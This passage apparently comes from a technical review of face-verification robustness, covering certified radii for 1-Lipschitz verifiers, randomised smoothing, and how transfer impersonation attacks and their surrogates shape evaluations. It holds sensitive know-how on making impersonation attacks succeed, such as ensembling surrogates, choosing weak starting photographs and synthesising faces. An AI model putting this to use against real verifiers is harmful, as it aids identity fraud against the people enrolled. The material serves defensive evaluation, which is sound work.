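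A 2025 competition produced a much worse result. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) report an equal error rate of 39.24% on unaltered pairs for an entry trained with PGD-based attacks. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, and guessing would give 50%. The winning entry, which blurred each image before giving it to a pretrained FaceNet model, had a rate of 4.11%. The competition had no undefended version of the adversarially trained entry, so the entry's design or training data may explain much of the difference. Tremoço and colleagues say that the success of adversarial training depends heavily on implementation.

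Related tasks offer better-controlled comparisons. Person re-identification matches images of a person across different cameras, and its models also have to handle people absent from training. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) reports that ordinary adversarial training reduced the share of searches that ranked the right person first from 94.57% to 88.66% on one dataset. The paper's own method raised it only to 89.25%. On another dataset, the share fell from 88.06% to 76.26%, and the new method recovered about two points. For one model, each pass through the training data took 328.5 seconds with adversarial training and 20.7 seconds without it.

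Place recognition, which finds where a photograph was taken by matching it to others, shows a larger improvement. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the hardened model close to the pretrained one. One model trained this way lost 4.6 points of accuracy on unaltered images and put the right place first in 47.3% of searches under attack. Plain adversarial training exceeded that robustness only after losing 14.3 points, though it eventually reached 56.1%. The new method therefore achieves moderate robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy, but does not match the highest robustness of plain adversarial training.

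In image classification, where researchers have worked on robustness longest, robust models are still much less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) found a substantial gap even between models with the same architecture. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the robust models classified between 50% and 84% of unaltered images correctly, against about 94% for the best ordinary reference model.

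## How a certificate for a face verifier works

Unlike adversarial training, a certificate proves that no pixel change within the certified radius can make an attack succeed on one particular pair of photographs. The proof holds however the attacker found the change, so it covers transfer attacks from any surrogate model and attackers who have the target's weights and unlimited computing power.

*Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presented the first certificate for open-set face recognition. The proof requires only that the model be 1-Lipschitz. Researchers already used this condition to certify image classifiers, but deriving a radius from it takes a different argument for faces.

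### Why a classifier's certificate does not fit

A classifier scores each name on a fixed list and outputs the name with the highest score. If the classifier is 1-Lipschitz, a pixel change of Euclidean length r moves the vector of scores by a Euclidean distance of at most r. In the worst case, the leading score falls by r/√2 and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, which narrows the lead by √2 × r. No change shorter than M/√2 can therefore overturn a lead of M. If the right name leads by 1, the certified radius is about 0.71.

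Paik and colleagues point out that open-set face recognition has no predetermined classes, so a verifier has no class scores from which to compute a lead. Developers could certify the naming task that they use in training, but that would not rule out false matches, because photographs of two strangers can come within the match threshold without the model changing the name it gives either one.

The certificate also has to take the embedding's length into account, even though cosine similarity ignores it. A 1-Lipschitz model limits the distance an embedding can move, but the verifier compares directions, and the same movement can turn a short embedding further than a long one. Moving an embedding of length 1 by 0.1 turns it by at most 5.7°, while moving one of length 0.2 by the same amount can turn it by up to 30°.

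### From a pixel change to an angle

Developers make a model 1-Lipschitz by building it from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. The limits on how much each layer can increase distances multiply, so if no layer can increase them, the whole model can't either. Ten layers that could each increase distances by 10% could together increase them by a factor of 2.6. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) notes that calculating the overall limit for an existing network takes a lot of computation, which is why researchers design the layers to respect it from the start.

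Let n be the length of the embedding of the impostor's photograph, before the verifier discards length, and let θ be its angle to the target's template. The attacker changes the photograph by δ, whose Euclidean length is at most r, and cannot change the template. Because the model f is 1-Lipschitz,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ ≤ r

so the new embedding lies somewhere in a ball of radius r around the old one.

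If r is less than n, the ball does not contain the origin, and the embedding's direction turns furthest when the line from the origin to the new embedding just touches the ball. That line, the original embedding and the ball's radius at the point of contact form a right-angled triangle. The original embedding is the hypotenuse, of length n, and the radius, of length r, is opposite the angle between the two directions. The largest possible turn is therefore arcsin(r/n).

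In the worst case the whole turn is towards the template, which leaves an angle of θ − arcsin(r/n). The verifier rejects any pair whose angle is larger than arccos τ, so the rejection stands as long as θ − arcsin(r/n) is larger than arccos τ. Rearranged, the condition is

r < n × sin( θ − arccos τ )

The expression in brackets is the angular gap, the number of degrees by which the pair misses acceptance. The formula holds for gaps of up to 90°. For a wider gap the radius is n, because a change of that size could move the embedding to the origin, and from there it could go in any direction. At the thresholds verifiers use, only embeddings that point in nearly opposite directions have a gap that wide.

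The result agrees with Paik and colleagues' account of their theorem, in which the certified radius is proportional to the length of the embedding and has an upper limit. In the formula, doubling n doubles the radius, and the radius never exceeds n because a sine never exceeds 1.

The angle formula can be checked against a result from Ghazanfari and colleagues, who studied how to measure how alike two images look to people. They proved that if a 1-Lipschitz model produces embeddings of length 1, a pixel change of length r alters the cosine similarity by at most r. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.05 therefore stays below a threshold of 0.231 for changes of length up to 0.181. The angle formula with n = 1 gives 0.182.

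The certified radius is a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful change. The derivation assumes that the attacker can move the embedding by the full distance r in the worst direction, but a real network's embedding may move less. The smallest successful change may therefore be several times the radius. If a change inside the radius succeeds, there is an error in the proof or the code, or the network is not 1-Lipschitz.

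### An example at the strict threshold

Kim and colleagues tested the model that Paik and colleagues released and found that its strict threshold on LFW was 0.231. At this threshold, the model accepts a pair of faces if the angle between their embeddings is at most 76.6°.

If an impostor's embedding is at right angles to the target's template, the cosine is 0 and the gap is 90° − 76.6° = 13.4°. The sine of the gap is 0.231, so the radius is 0.231n. For a pair at right angles, the sine of the gap always equals τ. If the cosine is 0.05 instead, the angle is 87.1°, the gap is 10.5° and the radius drops to about 0.18n. At a cosine of 0.2, the gap is 1.8° and the radius is 0.03n.

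The embedding length n converts these figures into pixel changes. To certify a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the model needs a length of about 2.2 for the pair at right angles, 2.7 for the pair at 0.05 and 16 for the pair at 0.2. Changes of up to 8/255 per colour value can add up to a Euclidean change of 6.1, and covering all of them would take a length of about 26 even for the pair at right angles.

An average radius can therefore be misleading. Suppose that impostor scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.075, which puts the strict threshold at about 0.231. The typical pair has a radius near 0.23n, but about 4% of pairs have a radius below 0.1n, and one pair in a thousand has none because the verifier already accepts it. Among photographs of 5,000 strangers, roughly 190 would have a radius below 0.1n for a given target. An attacker who can choose the starting photograph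 will look for one of these, and can use a surrogate model to help find it. Evaluators should report the share of impostor pairs certified at a stated change, or the lowest radii, rather than the mean.

### How the threshold changes the radius

Raising τ reduces the largest accepted angle, which widens the gap for every rejected pair and so increases its radius against impersonation. For a genuine pair that the verifier accepts, the gap is arccos τ − θ, which is how much the angle can grow before the verifier rejects the pair. The same derivation gives a radius of n × sin(arccos τ − θ), which shrinks as τ rises.

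Kim and colleagues also give the model's best-accuracy threshold, 0.165, at which its FAR was 3.2%. The table applies the formula at both thresholds, where n is the length of the embedding the attacker tries to move.

| Pair | Radius at τ = 0.165 | Radius at τ = 0.231 |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor, cosine 0 | 0.165n | 0.231n |
| Impostor, cosine 0.05 | 0.115n | 0.182n |
| Impostor, cosine 0.15 | 0.015n | 0.082n |
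| Impostor, cosine 0.2 | none, already accepted | 0.032n |
| Genuine, cosine 0.5 | 0.350n | 0.286n |
| Genuine, cosine 0.3 | 0.138n | 0.072n |

Both columns use the same network, so the change in threshold alone raises the radius for the impostor at 0.15 more than fivefold and roughly halves the radius for the genuine pair at 0.3. A developer could bring the certified radii against impersonation close to the formula's maximum by setting τ so high that the verifier rejects almost everyone. A certified radius against impersonation is therefore hard to interpret without the TAR at the same threshold. Kim and colleagues measured a TAR of 83.97% for this model at a threshold of 0.231, so about one genuine pair in six failed.

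### Why ordinary training gives tiny radii

Paik and colleagues found that the theorem needs care in practice because the bounds were very small when they applied a training method to typical face recognition systems.

The formula suggests that this happens because margin losses such as ArcFace and CosFace depend only on angles, so they do not reward long embeddings. If a developer shrank every embedding to a hundredth of its length, every cosine would stay the same, and so would the loss, the FAR and the TAR. The model would still be 1-Lipschitz, but every certified radius would shrink to a hundredth of its size. The developer could not enlarge the radii by stretching every embedding a hundredfold, because that would also stretch the distances between embeddings and break the 1-Lipschitz condition.

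Paik and colleagues proposed an alternative training method that produces a certifiably robust model with large bounds. Training can enlarge a radius only by lengthening the embedding or widening the angular gap. Ordinary training with margin losses already works on the angles but does not address the length. The model they released has 22 convolutional layers. According to Kim and colleagues, it was trained on the MS1MV3 face collection with the ElasticFace-Cos+ loss, which is related to CosFace but varies its margin during training.

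Ghazanfari and colleagues handled length differently. Their model adds the same fixed vector to every embedding to make it longer, then shortens any embedding longer than 1 to exactly 1. If an embedding is still shorter than 1, the guarantee does not apply and the system gives no answer, although this never happened on their test set. A face verifier could reject the match in such cases, which would be safe against impersonation.

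However, lengthening embeddings by adding the same vector to all of them also reduces the angles between them. For example, two embeddings of length 1 at right angles have a cosine of 0. Adding to both a vector of length 3 that is perpendicular to each raises their lengths to 3.16, but it also raises their cosine to 0.9 and reduces the angle between them to 26°. Embeddings of different people become more similar, so the strict threshold has to rise and the angular gaps narrow.

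No training method can make a correct certified radius larger than the distance between the impostor's photograph and an accepted photograph of the target, because replacing one with the other is itself a pixel change. If the two photographs are crops of 112 by 112 pixels that differ by 0.2 in every colour value, that distance is about 39.

The theorem gives a certified radius in the Euclidean norm, but adversarial training budgets usually limit the largest change to any one colour value. An evaluator has to convert one into the other before comparing them.

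Researchers often summarise certified models by their certified accuracy, which for a verifier is the share of test pairs that it classifies correctly and also certifies against changes of a stated size. On LFW half of the pairs are genuine, so this figure combines protection against impersonation with protection against evasion, and a stricter threshold improves the first but weakens the second. To judge protection against impersonation, an evaluator has to recompute the figure for impostor pairs alone at the strict threshold.

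Larger 1-Lipschitz networks may reduce the loss of accuracy. Such networks have been hard to scale, but *LipNeXt* describes a design that reaches a billion parameters and has the best standard and certified accuracy of its kind on several small-image datasets. Those results are for classifiers, and a face model built this way would also need long embeddings.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for a network of any design. The system adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value and p the probability that a noisy copy gives the most common answer. If p is above one half, the answer cannot change for any Euclidean change smaller than

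R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ at 0.25 and p at 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

This method was developed for classifiers, but it also works for a verifier, because accepting or rejecting an image against one fixed template is a two-class classification. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies it to perceptual hashes, short codes that platforms use to recognise copies of known images. The registered reference image is fixed, and the attacker may alter only the image submitted later. The certificate guarantees that a match remains a match, which protects against evasion. For impersonation, the evaluator needs the opposite guarantee, that a rejection remains a rejection, so p becomes the probability that the verifier rejects a noisy copy. As with any other defence, the evaluator has to reset the strict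 threshold with the defence in place, which here means with the noise switched on.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so evaluators estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and put a lower confidence limit into the formula. The guarantee therefore holds only with a stated probability. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 100,000 noisy copies each took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per photograph. *RRISE* reduces this time by training a second network to predict the outcome of the sampling. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies give the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only 3.8σ. A 1-Lipschitz verifier needs no sampling, since one pass through the network gives the embedding, its length and the radius.

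### Smoothing the embedding instead of the decision

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the embeddings of the noisy copies rather than counting decisions. They begin by measuring how well an image's embedding withstands noise. Let s be the average cosine between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the clean image, and let S = (1 + s)/2, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes the image by at most r, and r/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(S), then

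cos( attacked, clean ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ ) − 1

where "attacked" is the averaged embedding of the altered image and "clean" the ordinary embedding of the original.

The bound applies to the similarity between an image and an altered version of itself, not between two people, so it has to be converted before it can show anything about impersonation. Suppose that s is 0.9, σ is 0.5 and r is 0.25. Then S is 0.95, Φ⁻¹(S) is 1.645, and the bound is about 0.75. A cosine of 0.75 allows the embedding to turn by 41°, but an impostor whose embedding is at right angles to the template needs a turn of only 13.4° to pass at τ = 0.231. The bound would have to be at least 0.973 to certify that rejection, which would require an s of about 0.993.

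Xia and colleagues tested CLIP, a general image model, with an added module that removes noise and steadies the embeddings. At the same σ and r, the average bound was 0.873, which allows a turn of 29°. The average radius within which the cosine is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.5 rose from 0.33 to 0.69 with the module. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a turn of 60°, so that radius would not protect a typical impostor pair at the threshold in the example. The tests used everyday photographs, for which CLIP's similarities are distributed differently, and a face model might do better.

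The mathematics behind the bound can also give a direct guarantee for a pair. Let the verifier accept an image when its noisy copies have an average cosine of at least τ with the template. If an impostor's average is 0, the rejection stands for changes smaller than

σ × [ Φ⁻¹( (1 + τ)/2 ) − Φ⁻¹( 1/2 ) ]

which is 0.29σ at τ = 0.231. Smoothing the decision gives 2.33σ if the verifier rejects 99% of the noisy copies, about eight times as much. A bound on the embedding has the advantage that developers can reuse it for any template and any threshold.

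Its running time depends on the number of copies. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 to compute their certificates but only eight when they defended a model that describes images, which added about 0.28 seconds per image. Eight copies give only a rough estimate of the average in the theorem, so that defence's good results under attack come from testing and are not certified.

Speaker recognition raises the same problem as face recognition because it also compares embeddings. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2025) adapted randomised smoothing to voices for classification and few-shot learning, in which the system learns each speaker from a few recordings. Both tasks assign a recording to one of a known set of speakers. A certificate that the nearest speaker stays the nearest does not show whether a stranger's recording comes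 within a fixed threshold of a particular speaker.

### Certificates against changes in appearance

Turning the head or putting on glasses changes many pixels by large amounts, so a pixel certificate does not cover either. *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2023) instead measures changes to the input of StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of 512 numbers into a picture of a face. It allows the list to move in only five directions, which correspond to pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses.

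Their certificate is a version of randomised smoothing. The system adds noise along the five directions, generates a face from each noisy list, and averages the probabilities that a classifier gives to each identity. Let p_A be the average for the leading identity and p_B the highest average for any other. If the noise on attribute i has standard deviation σᵢ, independently of the others, the identity cannot change while the attribute changes δᵢ satisfy

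√( Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) ≤ ½ × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

With p_A at 0.9 and p_B at 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.46. One attribute can change by up to 1.46 times its noise level, or several can change together, each by less. The permitted changes fill an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions that received more noise.

This certificate covers far larger visible changes than a pixel certificate, but it applies only to faces that the generator can produce and to a classifier with a fixed list of identities. It is meant to ensure that the classifier still identifies a person correctly after a change of pose or expression. The smoothing formula does not depend on what the classes mean, so replacing the classifier with a decision to accept or reject a face against one template would adapt the method to impersonation. The guarantee would then cover only faces close to one generated face, and an attacker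 could start from another.

### What each guarantee covers

| Certificate | What cannot change | Changes covered | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz verifier (Paik and colleagues) | The decision on one pair, with the template fixed | Euclidean pixel changes below n × sin(gap) | Certain |
| Smoothed decision (*Double Down on Defense*) | A match with one fixed reference | Euclidean pixel changes below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) | Holds with a stated probability |
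| Smoothed embedding (Xia and colleagues) | A minimum cosine between an image's attacked and clean embeddings | Euclidean pixel changes up to a chosen size | Depends on sampling |
| Smoothed attributes (Pérez and colleagues) | The name chosen from a fixed list | Five attributes of a generated face, within an ellipsoid | Depends on sampling |

The pixel certificates apply to the image that enters the certified network, which in a face verifier is usually the aligned crop, not the photograph that the user submits. A small change to the photograph might shift the detected eye positions. The crop would then be rotated or scaled differently, which can change its pixels by more than the certified radius. An evaluator who wants a guarantee for submitted photographs has to include detection and alignment in the proof, or at least measure how much the crop changes.

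Each pixel certificate also covers only images within a certain radius of one starting image. The certificate for a stranger's photograph does not cover images outside that radius, such as the synthesised faces that Kim and colleagues used to attack the model from Paik and colleagues. An evaluator can still compute the angle and length for a synthesised face, but if the verifier already accepts that face as the target, the certificate only guarantees that the verifier will still accept it after small changes.

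## Choosing transfer attacks, and what earlier tests found

Every defence has a stated range of image changes, either the budget used in training or the certified radius, but an impostor can go outside it. A fair test therefore needs some attacks within that range, where the defence should work, and some outside it.

### What each kind of attack can reveal

Bounded pixel attacks alter the impostor's own photograph within a perturbation budget. The attacker needs a surrogate model and a photograph of the person they want to impersonate. Because the evaluator can match the budget to the defence, these attacks test whether the defence works as its developers intended.

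Attack budgets often differ from the budgets used in adversarial training. Zhong and Deng allowed changes of up to 10 colour steps, and later studies followed them, whereas Yang and colleagues trained their defended models against changes of up to 8. Changing every colour value by 10 steps gives a Euclidean change of 7.6, which may be far outside a certified radius. An attack that succeeds at this budget therefore contradicts a certificate only if its actual change was smaller than the radius.

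An attack's success rate also depends on its objective. Attacks borrowed from image classification are designed to change the name that the surrogate assigns to a face, while attacks on verifiers are designed to move the face's embedding towards the target's. Zhong and Deng compared the two at a FAR of 0.1%, with the same budget and the same pair of models. The name-based attack succeeded on 31.9% of pairs and the embedding-based attack on 66.0%, so an evaluator who used only the name-based attack would have missed about half of the successes.

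Attribute and makeup attacks change the face's appearance, and no norm limits the change. *Adv-Attribute* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2022) used the StyleGAN face generator to edit five attributes of the impostor's photograph: smile, eyeglasses, moustache, blur and pale skin. Makeup attacks change only part of the face, for example by adding eye shadow. The attacker needs a generator as well as a surrogate. Testing with these attacks shows whether a defence built for small pixel changes also protects against natural-looking changes that follow a different pattern.

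Attacks that blur a photograph or add glasses need an extra control, because these edits can raise the similarity score even when made without a surrogate. They may do so by removing details that distinguish two people. The evaluator should therefore submit faces with ordinary versions of the same edits and report how many the verifier accepts.

Attacks that use synthesised faces, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, test the verifier on images that may be far from any photograph covered by the perturbation budget used in training or by the certificate.

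For any attack, the evaluator can also check whether an accepted image still matches the impostor. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, found that it often does. They made images on one undefended model and tested them on two others at a FAR of 0.1%. On average, 25.6% of the images passed as the target, but only 2.2% did not match the impostor on one model and 18.2% on the other. A bank might therefore catch some successful impersonations by comparing new images with those of known fraudsters.

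### Why the surrogate matters

Yang and colleagues made attack images on each of 15 ordinarily trained models and tested them on the other 14. The attacks transferred well between models from the same architecture family and between models trained with similar margin losses. Images made on FaceNet, which has a different architecture and a distance-based loss, transferred worst. Small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easy targets. These tests used thresholds chosen for best accuracy, so the success rates are not comparable with those at the strict threshold, though the pattern may still hold there.

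Attacks transfer better when the surrogate and target have similar architectures. Zhong and Deng used a basic embedding-based attack on a ResNet-50 surrogate to attack three targets at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. All the models shared the same training photographs and loss. The attack success rate was 39.9% on SENet-50, which is closely related to ResNet-50, 13.5% on MobileNet and 11.6% on Inception-ResNet.

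In their results, the surrogate with the most similar loss did not always give the strongest attack. Among four ResNet-50 models trained on the same photographs, CosFace and ArcFace have the most similar losses, yet images made on the CosFace model fooled the ArcFace model in only 31.6% of attempts. Images made on a model trained with a triplet loss, which has no angular margin, fooled it in 61.3%. An evaluator can reasonably choose one surrogate for its similar loss, but should not assume that it gives the strongest attack.

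Training data made an even larger difference. Zhong and Deng also trained the same architecture with the same loss on four face datasets. The basic attack succeeded in 32% to 66% of attempts when the surrogate was trained on VGGFace2, but in only 5% to 11% when it was trained on CASIA-WebFace. An evaluator who had only the CASIA-WebFace surrogate might have concluded that the other models were fairly robust.

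A stronger attack narrowed this gap. It varied both the image and the surrogate during the search, so the result depended less on any one model. With the CASIA-WebFace surrogate, its ASR was between 64.0% and 85.6%. A low ASR may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a robust target, so the evaluator should keep strengthening the attack, within the same budget, until the ASR stops rising.

A fair test should include several surrogates, at least one with the target's architecture and at least one that is adversarially trained. In the image classification experiment by Zhang and colleagues, attacks made on a PGD-AT surrogate fooled a TRADES model far more often than attacks made on an ordinarily trained surrogate. The face studies described below made their images on ordinarily trained surrogates, so they may understate what an attacker could achieve against defended targets.

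Attackers can also combine surrogates to make one image. *Adv-TGD* assumes full use of three models, and Jia and colleagues used two at a time. An attacker could instead make one image on each surrogate and submit them all, which gives four tries with four surrogates. The evaluator should report the ASR for each surrogate and the share of pairs for which at least one image succeeded.

### How mismatched preprocessing can flatter a defence

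An altered crop often passes through further processing before it reaches the target network. The target may detect the eyes in slightly different places, cut the crop differently or resize it, and each of these can weaken the attack's pattern of pixel changes. Suppose the attack raises one pixel by 8 steps, lowers the next by 8, and so on across the image. If the target halves the image's size by averaging neighbouring pixels, the whole pattern disappears. Real attack patterns are less regular, so they usually lose only part of their effect.

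Results from Yang and colleagues suggest how large the effect can be. When they randomly resized and padded images before passing them to an ordinarily trained model, the median smallest change needed for impersonation under the iterative white-box attack was 4.77 colour steps, compared with medians of 0.77 to 1.41 for the 15 ordinarily trained models without this step.

An evaluator comparing defences can easily mistake such a difference for robustness. For example, the evaluator might take the undefended model and the surrogate from one software library and the defended model from another. If the two libraries align faces differently, the attack images will suit the undefended model but be distorted when they reach the defended one. The ASR against the defended model then falls even if its training had no effect.

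One solution is to give every model the same crops. Yang and colleagues detected and aligned all faces in the same way, cropped them to 112 by 112 pixels, and then only resized them to fit each model. This favours the attacker, who would not normally know how the target aligns faces, but it helps isolate the effect of the defence.

Another option is to submit whole photographs and let each verifier process them as it would in use. Zhong and Deng prepared their public test set, TALFW, for this purpose. It contains 4,069 altered LFW photographs at their original size of 250 by 250 pixels. They mapped the changes back from the aligned crop so that models with different alignment methods can use the photographs.

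Attack design can reduce the problem too. When Zhong and Deng made their attack robust to small shifts, rotations and changes of scale, its ASR on one pair of models rose from 26.8% to 73.9%. Those models shared an architecture and a loss, so some of the gain probably came from overfitting the surrogate less rather than from tolerating preprocessing.

Three checks can reveal a mismatch before the evaluator credits the defence:

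- Measure TAR with the same preprocessing as in the attack test. An unexpectedly low TAR may mean that the model is receiving faces in the wrong position, size or colour format.
- Run the undefended model with the defended model's preprocessing and repeat the attack. If its ASR also falls, preprocessing explains at least part of the apparent protection.
- Attack the defended model directly, using its weights and its full preprocessing, with the same budget. If this white-box attack succeeds less often than the transfer attack, it is not finding the most damaging changes, and its low ASR is no evidence of robustness.

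### Earlier results and their thresholds

Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative earlier test. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters*, they attacked defended and undefended versions of the same architectures at a FAR of 0.1%. The table lists their results with those of the other studies. Only the rows marked "yes" use the strict threshold.

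| Test | Surrogate | Target | Threshold | ASR | Strict threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Deng, strongest pixel attack | One undefended model | Undefended, trained on other photographs | FAR 0.1% | 64.0–96.8% | Yes |
| Zhou, Yin and colleagues, pixel attack | Versions of one undefended model | Undefended | FAR 0.1% | 42.6–99.4% | Yes |
| Zhou, Yin and colleagues, pixel attack | Versions of one undefended model | Adversarially trained | FAR 0.1% | 31.1–74.0% | Yes |
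| Jia and colleagues, attribute edits | Two undefended models | Undefended | FAR 1% | 31.8–50.2% | No |
| Jia and colleagues, attribute edits | Two undefended models | PGD-AT | Cosine 0.233, FAR not stated | 53.3–63.0% | No |
| Jia and colleagues, attribute edits | Two undefended models | TRADES | Cosine 0.637, FAR not stated | 26.3–34.1% | No |

Even the tests in the strict rows use different targets and face pairs, so small differences between studies mean little. None of these tests included a certified model.

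### Adversarially trained targets at the strict threshold

The defended models in the 2025 study came from an earlier paper by the same group, *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2022). The group trained four architectures with MTER, a form of adversarial training that Zhong and Deng had designed for face models. Unlike PGD-AT and TRADES, MTER uses triplets of embeddings, so the results may not carry over to those two methods.

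Zhou, Yin and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 10 colour steps and used the same 1,000 LFW pairs as the 2022 study. They assume that the attacker can train many more versions of the surrogate on a public face collection and make one image that works on all of them. The 2024 version of the paper gives results for three surrogates, and the 2025 version for a fourth. Each cell gives the ASR on the undefended target, then on the defended one.

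| Surrogate | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | – / 74.0% | 99.4% / 69.9% | 90.3% / 42.0% | 96.4% / 57.7% |
| IRSE50 | 74.4% / 57.9% | – / 68.2% | 89.8% / 38.3% | 98.3% / 59.7% |
| FaceNet | 42.6% / 47.3% | 65.0% / 45.4% | – / 54.0% | 56.9% / 31.1% |
| MobileFace | 67.7% / 55.4% | 98.2% / 66.4% | 90.8% / 42.6% | – / 71.6% |

Adversarial training lowered the ASR in 11 of the 12 combinations where the surrogate and target had different architectures. In the twelfth, with FaceNet as the surrogate and IR152 as the target, the ASR was slightly higher against the defended model than against the undefended one. With 1,000 pairs, each of these two rates is uncertain by about three percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance, but the defence clearly gave little or no protection there.

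Each surrogate had its highest ASR against the defended target that shared its architecture, which agrees with what Yang and colleagues found for undefended models. FaceNet was again the weakest surrogate against undefended targets. The link with architecture was less consistent on a second dataset, CelebA-HQ, where images made on IR152 succeeded against the defended IRSE50 in 61.5% of attempts and against the defended IR152 in 53.5%.

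How much the defence seems to help depends heavily on the attack. Averaged over the same 12 combinations, it lowered the ASR of the strong attack from 80.8% to 51.1%, a little over a third. The tables in the two versions also include a basic embedding-based attack with the same pixel budget, whose average ASR fell from 23.6% to 5.0%, almost four-fifths. An evaluator who ran only the basic attack would have reported that the defended models stopped 95% of attempts.

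Most of the difference came from how the attack used its surrogate. With MobileFace alone as the surrogate, the average ASR on the four defended models was 5.2%. Adding versions of MobileFace from different stages of training raised it to 32.9%, and making those versions harder to fool during the search raised it to 59.0%. The defended models and their thresholds stayed the same.

These ASRs still need TARs at the same thresholds beside them, and because the thresholds come from LFW, the models' true FARs may differ.

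Zhou, Zhou and colleagues attacked three of the same defended models at a FAR of 0.1%, with MobileFace as the surrogate. Their method refines an existing attack so that the image is less likely to match the impostor. It also made impersonation more successful against the defended models, but they plotted the success rates without listing the numbers.

### Results at other thresholds

Zhong and Deng tested one adversarially trained model, but not at a fixed FAR. Its accuracy on the altered photographs in TALFW was 82.2%, compared with 54.2% for the undefended model. Blurring each image gave 78.0%, so adversarial training was only about four points better than a defence that needs much less computation. Like certified accuracy on LFW, these figures combine resistance to impersonation with resistance to evasion.

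That model also classified 99.6% of unaltered LFW pairs correctly, compared with 99.8% for the undefended one. This is a far smaller loss than in RobFR, where PGD-AT reached only 91.3%. Zhong and Deng selected defences that kept at least 99% accuracy on LFW, so they may have used a milder form of training. Without a white-box test of the same model, it is hard to tell how much robustness they gave up for this accuracy.

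Jia and colleagues' attribute attack succeeded in 53% to 63% of attempts on the PGD-AT model but in only 32% to 50% on undefended models. The difference is more likely due to the thresholds than to PGD-AT making a verifier easier to impersonate. Jia and colleagues set a FAR of 1% for the undefended models but kept what they call the original thresholds for the defended ones, without stating the FAR.

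Results from a weak, single-step attack in the same study suggest that the PGD-AT model's threshold was very loose. The attack succeeded in at most 5.1% of attempts on the undefended models but in 20.1% to 25.6% on PGD-AT. On each dataset, its ASR on PGD-AT varied by no more than 0.2 percentage points whichever two surrogates the researchers used. The success of a transfer attack normally depends more on the surrogate, so the verifier probably accepted many of these pairs without any attack. The weakest attribute attack in the comparison had an equally steady ASR of about 12% on one dataset. A FAR of around 10% would be consistent with both results. It would also be consistent with the estimate of 8.7% for RobFR's PGD-AT model, which assumes that half of that model's errors were false acceptances.

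The TRADES model had a higher threshold and a lower attack success rate (ASR), but this does not show that TRADES is the better defence. The single-step attack succeeded in only 6.6% to 8.4% of attempts on the TRADES model, which suggests that the model's false acceptance rate (FAR) was lower.

Comparisons between attacks on the same model are safer because the threshold is the same for all of them. On PGD-AT, a makeup attack succeeded in 27.6% to 43.0% of attempts and an iterative pixel attack in 30.4% to 42.3%, both well below the attribute attack. Jia and colleagues allowed the pixel attacks a maximum change of 0.3. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is about 76 colour steps, more than nine times the usual training budget of 8. Even the pixel attacks therefore went far beyond the changes that adversarial training normally covers.

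The resilience track of the 2025 competition described by Tremoço and colleagues included defended models, one of them adversarially trained. Its equal error rates can't be compared with an ASR at a FAR of 0.1%, but they roughly indicate how usable the entries would be at that threshold. If genuine and impostor scores follow bell curves of equal width, the winning entry would have a TAR of about 65% and the adversarially trained entry only about 0.5%. A low ASR against the adversarially trained entry would therefore be little evidence of robustness, because it would also reject almost all genuine matches.

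## The direct comparison at one in a thousand

Kim and colleagues tested one certified and four adversarially trained face verifiers against the face-generation attack they presented at NeurIPS in 2025. In an appendix to their July 2025 preprint, they set each verifier's threshold to a FAR of 0.1% on LFW and submitted synthetic faces made using an undefended surrogate model. The certified model accepted more of these faces than any of the adversarially trained models did, but the adversarially trained models rejected between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs.

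### A new face instead of an altered photograph

The attacker needs a photograph of the target, a surrogate model, and a generator that turns the surrogate's embeddings into pictures of faces. The attacker picks an attribute the target lacks, such as being female if the target is a man. The generator then produces a face with that attribute whose embedding is close to the target's.

To explain why such a face usually exists, Kim and colleagues conjecture that the embeddings of faces with a common attribute include a whole lower-dimensional slice of the embedding space. They used 100-dimensional slices of a 512-dimensional space. For a randomly chosen direction, the squared cosine of the angle to the nearest point in such a slice averages 100/512, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.44, or an angle of 64°. The surrogate's threshold on LFW was a cosine of 0.243, so a face at that point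 would pass easily. On the surrogate itself, between 83.5% and 99.7% of the faces succeeded, depending on the attribute.

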